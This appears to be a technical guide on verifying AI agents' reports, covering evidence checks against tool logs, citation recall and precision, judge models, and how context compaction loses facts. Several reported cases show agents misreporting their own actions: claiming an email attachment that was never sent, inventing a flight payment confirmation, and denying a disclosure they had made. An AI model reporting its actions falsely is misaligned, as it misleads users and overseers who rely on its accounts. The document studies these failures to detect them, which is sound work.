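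When an agent writes an email, any wrong detail reaches someone who can't see the evidence record. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor checks only an answer's main values, but every figure, date and name in an outgoing message needs a source. When the agent calls the email tool, the harness should run these checks before sending the message.

Checking an agent's statements about its own actions requires comparing them with the arguments of its calls. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. An agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but the logged call had no attachment. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be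 able to attach it.

A model that graded the run afterwards noticed the discrepancy. Ordinary code could have found it in time, because the body contained the word "attached" and the attachment field was empty. If the field contains a file, the code should also compare the file's name with the one in the message.

In another task, agents guessed email addresses instead of looking them up. Six messages went to an address at angsana.com, but the employee's address was at angsanacapital.com. The name before the @ was correct, so a check on names alone would have missed the error. A harness should require the complete address to appear in a tool result or in the user's request.

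A third agent had to book a flight through a browser. It clicked the "Pay" button, and the tool returned an instruction to take a new snapshot of the page. The agent waited instead, then reported a payment confirmation message that no tool had returned. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. After another click, the agent claimed to see the reservation, added two flights to the user's calendar with a reservation number, and told the user the booking was complete.

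The log of this run contains successful clicks and two successful calendar entries, but none of them shows that the booking exists. If the calendar repeated the reservation number in its reply, the harness should ignore that copy, as it would when checking a quotation. The table lists suitable evidence for some common reports.

| Words in the draft | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| "I sent it to Maria" | A completed email call with Maria's full address |
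| "The handbook is attached" | The handbook's file name in the attachment field |
| "The meeting is on Tuesday at 2 pm" | A calendar entry with the same time, on a date that falls on a Tuesday |
| "Your flight is booked" | A confirmation page or booking record fetched after payment |
| "I removed the passwords" | The saved file, without the passwords that the original contained |
| "I didn't mention the risk rating" | Every message to that customer, without the rating |

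The last row also comes from the joint test. An agent told a customer that their account had a "critical" internal risk level, then reported that it had not revealed the internal flags. To check a claim that something did not happen, the harness has to search all the relevant calls, since finding no disclosure in one message doesn't rule it out in the others.

The two institutes each ran 12 tasks ten times with each of three models, for 720 runs in total. Baek and colleagues don't say how many runs contained a false report of an action, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

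### Correct claims that fail these checks

Requiring a source for every statement will rule out some sentences that belong in a good answer. "A quarter lasts three months" is general knowledge that won't appear in an announcement, and "A 3% fall is small" is an inference, so no field will contain it. Details such as an order number may come from the user, so the harness should store the user's messages in the record as a separate kind of source.

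When an agent promises a future action, such as "I'll send the report tomorrow", there is no call to check yet. But an agent that stops running after its answer can keep the promise only if it has scheduled a task, so the harness can check for that task instead.

How strict the checks should be depends on where the claim will go. A database field for revenue should accept only sourced or recomputed values, because its later users won't see any explanation. A written report can also include general knowledge and inferences, if the model labels them. But the model should not be able to avoid the checks by choosing a label. If it marks "revenue was $5.82 million" as general knowledge, code should still look for a source, because the sentence gives a specific figure for the company the user asked about.

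## Checking that a citation supports its claim

The harness needs a support check for a claim such as "Revenue fell mainly because the company sold a division". The claim contains no quotation to search for or number to recompute, and a page that mentions both the fall and the sale may not attribute one to the other.

### From the draft to a verdict

The check takes five steps.

1. Split the draft into claims.
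2. Attach each claim to the sources it cites.
3. Confirm in the evidence record that the agent opened each source during this run.
4. Find the relevant passage in the recorded text.
5. Judge whether the passage supports the whole claim, part of it or none of it.

Code can split a draft into sentences, but "The company will publish its annual results in February and expects a recovery" makes two claims, and only the first is in R1. A model can split such sentences into separate claims. It should also replace words like "it" with what they refer to, because a judge given only "It fell 3%" can't identify what fell. The model may change a figure while rewriting, so code should confirm that every number and name in the original sentence appears in the resulting claims.

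Matching citations to claims requires a rule for how much text each citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) describes a parser that reads a report's Markdown and recognises numbered references, footnotes and links. When a citation ends a passage, the parser applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Many writers cite this way, but they also add their own comments in the same paragraph, and the rule attributes those to the source too. A developer who controls the agent's prompt can avoid the problem by requiring a citation immediately after each claim.

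Step 3 is a lookup in the log, which must include any calls sub-agents made, because a citation error can begin in their notes.

For step 4, a quotation or pointer already has a position in the text. For a paraphrase, the harness can rank the page's passages by their similarity to the claim and send the best few to the judge. Each passage should keep its heading and a few sentences on either side, because "Revenue fell 3%" has a different meaning under "Group results" than under "Europe". If the judge finds no support in these passages, the harness should send it the whole page before failing the claim.

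In step 5, it helps to distinguish a passage that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't address it. R1 contradicts claim (b), that revenue grew 3%, so the agent has to correct it. R1 contains nothing about (d), the expected recovery, so another source might still support it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise the verdicts for a whole draft.

> citation recall = claims that their citations together fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation
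>
> citation precision = citations that support their claim at least in part ÷ all citations

Suppose the agent has read the three-sentence version of R1 and a news article, R2: "The company sold its packaging division in August. The division employed 60 people." The agent's draft makes five claims.

| Claim | Cites | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell 3% in the third quarter. | R1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
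| Third-quarter revenue fell, and the company sold a division in August. | R1, R2 | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| The company will publish its annual results in February and expects a recovery. | R1 | No, only the first half | 1 of 1 |
| The packaging division employed 60 people. | R1 | No, the figure is in R2 | 0 of 1 |
| Revenue for the first nine months was $14.31 million. | Nothing | No | None |

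The citations fully support two of the five claims, so citation recall is 40%. Four of the five citations give their claims at least some support, so citation precision is 80%. If the agent cited both sources after every claim, four of the five claims would have full support, and recall would rise to 80%. But only six of the ten citations would support their claims at all, so precision would fall to 60%. A developer should therefore look at both figures.

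The results also depend on the rules for counting, so two systems' scores are comparable only if they were calculated under the same rules. If a citation earns no credit for supporting half of a claim when the claim as a whole remains unsupported, precision in the original draft drops from 80% to 60%. If the harness splits the third claim in two, recall rises from 40% to 50%.

### Invented and dead addresses

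A harness that logs its fetches can complete step 3 without visiting any pages. People who evaluate commercial products usually have only the finished report, so they have to test each URL.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited when answering 100 research questions. If an address returned an error, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed a dead address as stale if it had an archived copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

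Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the cited web addresses failed, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures and cited about 113 addresses per question. For OpenAI's research agent, only 3.5% were apparently invented, but another 6.6% were real pages that had since disappeared.

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have existed, which would make the estimate of invented addresses too high. Rao and colleagues nevertheless regard their rates as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visitors as failures. They also tested 168,021 addresses from three newer models and found that 4.2% to 9.4% failed. They took these addresses from the fields where each provider's interface lists its search results or sources, so the failures may come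 from the search tools as much as from the models.

Rao and colleagues' correction tool, urlhealth, is 83 lines of Python. It labels a URL as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. A model can call it while writing and replace any URL that fails. They gave it to three models for 435 questions.

| Model | Failed addresses without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
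| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but about 2.4% of GPT-5.1's final addresses still failed. The detailed results list 1.8% as probably hallucinated, in addition to the 0.6% that were dead. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocked requests. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified addresses from their earlier data in a real browser, 89% belonged to working sites.

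A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but continued for up to 14 rounds to propose addresses the tool had flagged. A harness should therefore enforce step 3 itself by rejecting any cited address that the agent didn't fetch.

### Entailment models and model judges

Software can judge support in two main ways. An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given R1 and "Revenue fell in the third quarter", it should give a high score for implication. These models are small and fast, but many can read only a few hundred words at a time. A model judge is an LLM that receives the claim, the passage and instructions, and returns a verdict with a reason. It can handle longer passages and less direct wording, but it costs more to run and may give different verdicts on different runs.

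Entailment models came into wide use for checking citations with early benchmarks such as ALCE (Gao and colleagues, 2023). On one of ALCE's question sets, even the best systems lacked complete citation support half the time, according to Rao and colleagues. Also in 2023, Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Those systems are long out of date, but the measures are still used.

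### Working links and unsupported claims

More recent systems usually cite pages that exist and discuss the right subject. Onweller and colleagues tested whether those pages support the claims they are cited for. They gave questions from a set of 130 to research agents built on 14 models, parsed the agents' reports and fetched every cited page. They then ran three tests on each claim-citation pair.

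- **Link Works** passes if the address returns readable content.
- **Relevant Content** passes if a model judge finds that the page covers the claim's topic.
- **Fact Check** passes if a model judge finds that the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. It fails if they are contradicted, absent or uncertain.

The first column of the table gives the share of questions for which the agent produced a report with valid citations.

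| Model | Cited reports | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
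| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, but Fact Check scores ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic learns very little about whether those pages support the claims.

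All the percentages in the first column are multiples of one thirtieth. Pixtral's 16.7%, for example, is 5 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives that figure. So each model probably answered 30 questions rather than 130, and Pixtral's Fact Check score comes from about five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also changed the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. Fact Check scores fell as the limit rose.

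| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link Works and Relevant Content stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to report facts accurately. But an agent may also write more specific claims after doing more research, and specific claims are harder to support. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

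The samples may also be small. The study doesn't give the number of citations at each limit, but most of the percentages are consistent with samples of anywhere from a few dozen to about 140, and 78.6% could be just 11 out of 14. GPT-5.4 lost 53 of its 62 points in the first and last steps of the table, with little change between 10 and 100 calls. Claude's decline is steadier and therefore more convincing, though much smaller.

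Several features of the design affect the scores.

Onweller and colleagues don't name the judge model. They calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements but don't report how often it agreed with people. If it scores text from its own model family higher, that bias could change the ranking. A judge that too readily accepts pages as support because they are on the right topic would raise all the scores. One that often answers "uncertain" would lower them, because that answer counts as a failure.

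The judge fetches the cited pages again after the run, so it may not see what the agent read. If a news site has since replaced the supporting paragraph, or shows the judge a subscription notice, a sound citation fails the check. This probably lowers the scores, though a later correction could also make a wrong claim appear supported.

The Relevant Content test uses only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 English words. The study doesn't mention a limit for Fact Check. If the same limit applied there, any fact further down the page would count as absent. This would lower scores most for agents that cite long reports. It could also explain part of the decline as tool calls increase, if deeper research leads to longer documents.

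**Judging citations separately.** If each citation were judged separately, the second claim in the five-claim example would fail twice, because neither R1 nor R2 supports all of it. Models that cite once per paragraph also score lower when a citation is applied to all the uncited sentences before it.

Most of these features would lower the measured rates of support, so the true rates may be higher. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini, since both models took the same tests. A harness can avoid the second and third problems by judging each claim against the complete text in its evidence record.

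### The right document but the wrong page

LLM judges are much better at recognising an unrelated source than a related one that doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with US court opinions and legal briefs, whose citations often name an exact page. Some test citations pointed to a different case, and others to the wrong page of the right case. Each of 14 model configurations read the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page (or the whole case if the citation named no page), then decided whether the citation supported the statement.

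The LLM judges caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Extra reasoning raised the share of wrong page numbers that GPT-5.4 caught in opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%.

One statement quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but its citation had been altered to point to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, with the explanation that the page "explicitly says" something similar, which it did not. GPT-5 gave this kind of explanation for about two thirds of the errors it missed. When the statement in a missed error included a quotation, the cited page lacked the quoted words 92% of the time. Searching the page for the quoted words would have caught those errors without a model.

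Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, which required the judges to look for any quoted words on the page, reject the citation if the words were missing, and judge that page rather than the case in general. Verma also added an example of a wrong page and told the judges not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The table shows results for court opinions.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
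|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 11.2% | 66.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Every judge caught more errors but flagged more sound citations. The prompt changed several things at once, so the effect of the quotation instruction alone is unknown. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 percentage points on citations with quotations and by 10.5 on those without, so the other changes must have helped too.

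The judges may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the "wrong" pages may support their statements, and some of the original citations may not support theirs.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose a model learned in training that the company's revenue was $4.82 million. It writes the figure, then searches for a page with the same figure and cites R1. The citation passes every support check, but the figure didn't come from R1. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call such a citation correct but not faithful. A faithful citation must also point to a passage that influenced the claim.

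Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether models choose citations after the fact. They had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

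With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points, but the agents weren't allowed to run their own searches.

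Rao and colleagues report that an earlier version of the planting test, by Wallat and colleagues, produced a much higher estimate of up to 57%. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the earlier test lacked a control without planted words. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited those passages somewhere. The rate was that high because they had chosen only passages the model already cited.

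Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite a passage that now contains the model's own words. In the Ledger example, though, the planted fragment stops before the end of the sentence, so a careful support check would reject the citation regardless of why the model chose it.

Abbas and colleagues used a more direct test. They changed a value, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the old one, it had relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that gave either value came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation.

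The rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-14B, 8.5% of answers came from memory when the date moved by two to five years, and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. A model may reject an absurd date where it would accept a plausible one, so the smaller changes are probably closer to ordinary use. Neither study tested the large commercial models that most agents use.

Abbas and colleagues report that entailment models did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers that used the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, but not their experiment, in which they had removed the remembered value from every passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's value for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5%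 of the cited answers that used the passages, so a plain search for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that entailment models can overlook a wrong date.

A reader who wants to confirm a fact usually needs only a correct citation, whether or not the model used the page. If the model's memory disagrees with the page, a good support check will find the conflict. Whether the model used the page matters more when someone needs to know why an agent acted, for example which document led it to refuse a loan. It also matters because several citations can look like independent research when the model remembered the answer and then looked for pages to match.

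No detector yet reliably identifies answers that didn't use the passages. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found is the difference between the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, but those probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Even with them, at least 55% of the answers flagged had used the passages. A developer can instead run the substitution test on a sample of tasks, for example by changing $4.82 million to $4.28 million in a copy of R1 and checking which figure the agent reports.

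### Code alone or code with a judge

Using only code is easiest to justify when each claim is a quotation or a value. Code can't invent a sentence to justify its verdict. It would also have caught the wrong dates that the entailment models missed and most of the quotations that GPT-5 missed in Verma's test.

Judges also flag sound citations, which someone then has to check. Suppose a report has 200 citations, ten of which point to the wrong page. At the rates for the stricter prompt, GPT-5 would catch about seven of the ten bad citations and flag 32 of the 190 sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about five and flag ten sound ones.

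Letting the judge search for evidence doesn't remove the problem. In the legal benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts contained at most two citations. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors.

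Some false alarms came from missing sources. The free legal database returned nothing for 132 correct citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. A harness should label a claim "not checked" if it can't obtain the source, and use "unsupported" only when a checker has read the text.

But code alone would pass too many bad citations. It can't tell whether a page attributes a fall in revenue to the sale of a division, or whether a source reports a claim only to reject it. LLM judges are useful for catching these errors. The GPT-5 agent found 83.2% of the citations that misrepresented what a case had decided, and Verma's judges rarely missed a citation to an unrelated case.

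For most written reports, the harness should therefore add a judge after the code checks, but the judge shouldn't be able to overrule a failed search. The judge should quote the exact words it counts as support for the claim. Code can then search the passage for those words and discard the verdict if they aren't there, which would catch many of GPT-5's invented explanations. This won't catch a judge that quotes a real sentence but misunderstands it, so a person should still read the passages behind the claims that matter most.

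A system that only fills database fields may not need a judge if each field has a quotation and the code can check the value, its unit and the item it describes against that quotation. In that case, a judge would mostly add cost and false alarms.

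## Summaries, compacted context and sub-agents' notes

A support check needs the original passage, but that passage may no longer be in the agent's context when the agent writes its report. A long run produces more text than the context can hold, so the harness or the model's provider removes old tool results or replaces them with summaries. The agent then writes from those summaries, and a poorly designed harness also checks the draft against them.

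### How a tool result leaves the context

The harness may truncate a result when it arrives, as Docker's software does by cutting the middle out of long results. R1 has only 91 characters, so it enters the context whole.

The provider may later clear the fetched announcement from the context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that does this on Anthropic's servers, by default once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The server removes the oldest tool results first, keeps the latest three, and leaves a placeholder to mark each missing result. The tool calls stay in place unless the developer clears them too, so the model still has a record that it fetched the announcement. Developers can also exempt a tool whose results the agent will need until the end.

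In compaction, a model summarises the older part of the context, and the summary replaces it. According to AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Bedrock, the API generates a summary when the input passes a threshold, puts it in a compaction block and continues from there. In later requests, the API drops everything before that block. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a different version where it is available. In that version, the developer requests the summary, substitutes it for the messages it covers, and can keep the most recent turns word for word.

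| What happens to the result | What the model still sees | Where the full text survives |
|---|---|---|
| The harness truncates it | The beginning and end | In the raw output, if the harness logged it |
| Anthropic's server clears it | The call and a placeholder | In the application's message history |
| The API compacts at a threshold | A summary | In the application's history, if it keeps the older messages |
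| The developer compacts on demand | A summary | Only in a separate copy, once the summary has replaced the messages |
| Anthropic's client library compacts | A summary | Only in a separate copy |

The client library overwrites the entire message history. In Anthropic's example, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. Anthropic advises against this method for tasks that need precise recall of early details, and writing a report full of figures is such a task.

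The developer may not be able to read the compacted conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a guide to its Inspect software, describes an option that has OpenAI or Anthropic compact the conversation and return a "provider-specific representation" of it. In all these cases, a harness that logged R1 when the tool returned it still has the full text.

### A claim that matches the summary

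Suppose the harness fetches R1 at 10:02 and compacts the context forty calls later. The model's summary includes this line:

> Q3 revenue about $4.8m, up 3%

At noon the agent writes, "Third-quarter revenue grew 3% to about $4.8 million." Claim (b) could arise this way even though the model read R1 correctly in the morning.

| Part of the claim | Summary | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| About $4.8 million | "about $4.8m" | "$4.82 million", which rounds to the same figure |
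| Grew 3% | "up 3%" | "down 3%" |

A harness that searches the model's current context will find both parts and pass the claim. A support check will also pass it if the harness supplies the summary as the passage. The error appears only when the harness compares the claim with R1.

The rule that a summary is not evidence follows from a short argument.

1. A claim is grounded only if a tool result supports it.
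2. A summary is model output. The model can misread a tool result when it writes a summary, just as it can when it writes a draft.
3. When the model writes the draft, it has the summary in its context but no longer has R1. The draft will therefore tend to agree with the summary, whether or not the summary is right.
4. A test that passes in both cases can't distinguish them. A match between the draft and the summary shows only that the model agrees with itself.

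Checking a claim against the summary it was copied from adds nothing, even if most summaries are accurate and the claim is therefore probably true. If 95% of the statements in a summary are accurate, then about 95% of the claims copied from it are accurate too, and the check passes all of them, including the inaccurate 5% it was supposed to catch.

Having a different model write the summary doesn't help much either. The drafting model still has no copy of R1 to check the summary against, so it will repeat any mistake the other model made.

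It is more useful to check the summary against R1 when the model writes it. The harness would then catch "up 3%" before the agent spent an hour explaining why the company was growing. But that check still relies on R1 as the evidence. The draft can also depart from a correct summary, so the harness has to compare the final claim with R1 anyway.

A summary can still tell the agent where to look. An agent that has collected forty tool results can use a note like "Third-quarter revenue: see R1" to find the right one, and if the note is wrong, the agent wastes one lookup.

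### Keeping summaries out of the record

The harness can label every piece of text as coming from a tool, the user or the model. The checks for quotations and values then search only text from tools and, if the developer allows it, from the user. The harness may keep the summaries in a separate log, because they help a developer find out where "up 3%" came from.

After compaction, the model's context could begin like this:

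```
NOTES WRITTEN BY THE MODEL. Not a source.
Third-quarter revenue: see R1.
Sale of the packaging division: see R2.
Still to do: compare with two competitors.
```

RESULTS YOU CAN REOPEN (list made by code)
R1   page fetcher   results announcement   10:02
R2   page fetcher   news article           10:05

Before quoting a result or giving a figure from it,
call open_result, for example open_result("R1", "revenue").
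```

Code should produce the list of tool results, because a model may leave out an identifier. The default summary prompt in Anthropic's client library has instructions to record decisions, errors, next steps and the paths of relevant files, but not call identifiers or exact wording. Developers can replace that prompt, but a list appended by code doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

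The open_result tool returns text from the evidence record instead of fetching the page again. The harness logs the call as another view of R1 and keeps the original time, so reopening an old result doesn't make it look new. If the agent asks for a part that the harness cut when the result first arrived, the log should show that the model has now seen it.

When a draft quotes R1, the harness checks whether the passage was in the context at that step. If it wasn't, the harness reopens R1 and has the model write the sentence again. A model that quotes R1 from a summary may get the words right and pass the containment check anyway. Reopening R1 still helps, because it puts "down 3%" back in the context, which makes the model less likely to write a misleading sentence around a genuine quotation.

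Summaries can get back into the record through files. Anthropic offers a memory tool that works with clearing. As the context nears its limit, the model gets a warning and can save important information to a file. When the agent later reads the file, the harness logs the text as a tool result, even though the model wrote it. If the file contains the false claim "revenue up 3%", a containment check would pass it.

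To prevent this, the harness should track the files that the agent writes and treat their contents as model output. If the agent edits an existing file, only the text from before the first edit counts as a source. The exception is a claim about the agent's own work, such as "I added a section on revenue", which should be checked against the edited file.

Some tools also return text that a model wrote. A page fetcher, for example, may answer a question about a page instead of returning the page. That answer arrives as a tool result, but it is only a model's account of the page, so the harness should also store the page itself and check the agent's claims against it.

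### What compaction loses

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, give three examples of compaction going wrong in real runs.

- **A lost candidate.** An agent had to find a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly confirmed "Tom" and still had to check "Declan" and "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian. Tom was the right answer, and the agent never returned to it.
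- **A changed instruction.** A coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary told it to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed.
- **A replaced name.** An agent looking for a publication about sideshow performers had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent searched for the wrong man.

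About 90% of the failures were pure omissions, like the lost candidate. An omission can lead the agent to report falsely that nothing was found, which the harness can check against the log. The replaced name is more like the revenue example, because if the agent had written that the performer was Jeffrey Hudson, its claim would have matched its summary.

Slipstream lets the agent continue on the full context while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary below 7 out of 10, the system repairs it before the agent uses it. The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4% to 8.5% in coding.

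Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised the success rate by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points in web research and by 2.6 to 8.8 points in coding, and shortened runs by 11% to 40%. Running compaction in the background accounted for most of the reduction in time, but without the judge that checks the summaries, accuracy barely changed, so the accuracy gain came from the checking. Judges with only two or three billion parameters preserved most of that gain.

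Chen, Pan and colleagues tested only two fairly small open models and, in the coding tests, compacted the context every few thousand tokens. The gains may be smaller for an agent that compacts once or twice in a run.

A more basic limit for reporting is that the judge reads the summary and the agent's next few steps, but not the original tool results. If those steps are about finding competitors, the judge can't tell from them that "up 3%" is wrong. The agent may not use the revenue figure again until it writes the report, long after the judge has accepted the summary.

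In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the loss with stronger models. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run after a quarter, half or three quarters of its steps and had a model shorten the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then had to finish the task from the summary. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across summaries from twelve models, and most often, 68.5% of the time, with summaries from Claude Opus 5.

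| Point of compaction | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| After 25% of the steps | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| After 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| After 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

Late compaction did the most harm in web research and the least in coding. A coding agent's work is in its files, which it can reread. An agent that had the files from the 75% point but no history still succeeded 71.9% of the time. A research agent's findings exist only in its context, unless the harness stores them somewhere the agent can reach.

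These figures probably overstate how much harm compaction does in ordinary use. The agent was allowed only as many further steps as the successful run had needed, so it had few to spare for looking anything up again. The tasks were also chosen because the agent had succeeded on them three times out of three. Some of those successes were lucky, and the agent would have failed a few of the tasks on a fourth attempt even without compaction.

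In the failed runs, summaries often presented an unconfirmed idea as settled. This happened in 56.7% of the runs in which the agent stopped too early and 46.0% of those in which it ran out of steps. An agent that reads "the company may have sold the division" can later find "the company sold the division" in its own notes. It then reports a guess as a fact, and checking the claim against those notes won't reveal the error.

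### Facts and instructions after compaction

Summaries can lose many of the exact figures in their source. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude 2,000 invented facts about drugs, each with a numerical value, and had it compress them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When they then asked for 20 of the values, Claude gave 8 correctly and said it didn't have the other 12.

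The 60% loss they report is implausibly low. A summary of 3,000 characters has 1.5 characters for each fact. Storing 40% of the values, at four characters each, would take 3,200 characters, even without the drug names. Their later test of several models also points to a larger loss. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled 25% of the facts when the text was compressed to half its length, and none at compression ratios of 5, 10 or 20.

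The lack of wrong answers is encouraging, but with only 20 questions the true error rate could still be above 10%. The test also asked for each value directly, which makes a missing value obvious. An agent writing a paragraph about revenue may be more likely to fill in a missing value with a plausible one.

Compaction can also remove instructions, and that loss is harder to notice. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The model kept 91% of them after one round of compaction, 62% after two, and 46% after three. It used the usual defaults in place of the lost requirements and didn't mention that anything was missing.

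In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and checked whether each appeared in the next summary. Only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build were missing, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Rules such as "Cite only pages you have opened" are instructions about how to work, so developers should put them in the system prompt, which stays in the context after compaction, and enforce them in code where possible.

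Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact outside the context as a small database entry with a subject, a property, a value and its source. In their compaction tests, looking up these entries gave the right value every time, since compaction doesn't change the database. In a separate test with awkwardly worded questions, 20% of lookups failed because the wording could lead the model to search for a property under the wrong name. A model may also extract the entries from text, in which case an entry such as "revenue, third quarter, up 3%" can be wrong in the same way as a summary. Each entry should therefore include the identifier of its tool result, and the harness should check the value against that result before storing it.

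*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes another approach, which removes old text by rule. The agent labels stretches of its work as exploration or action, and notes which explorations each action relied on. When the context gets too long, code removes the oldest actions first, because their effects are still visible in the files. It removes an exploration only after every action that depended on it has been removed.

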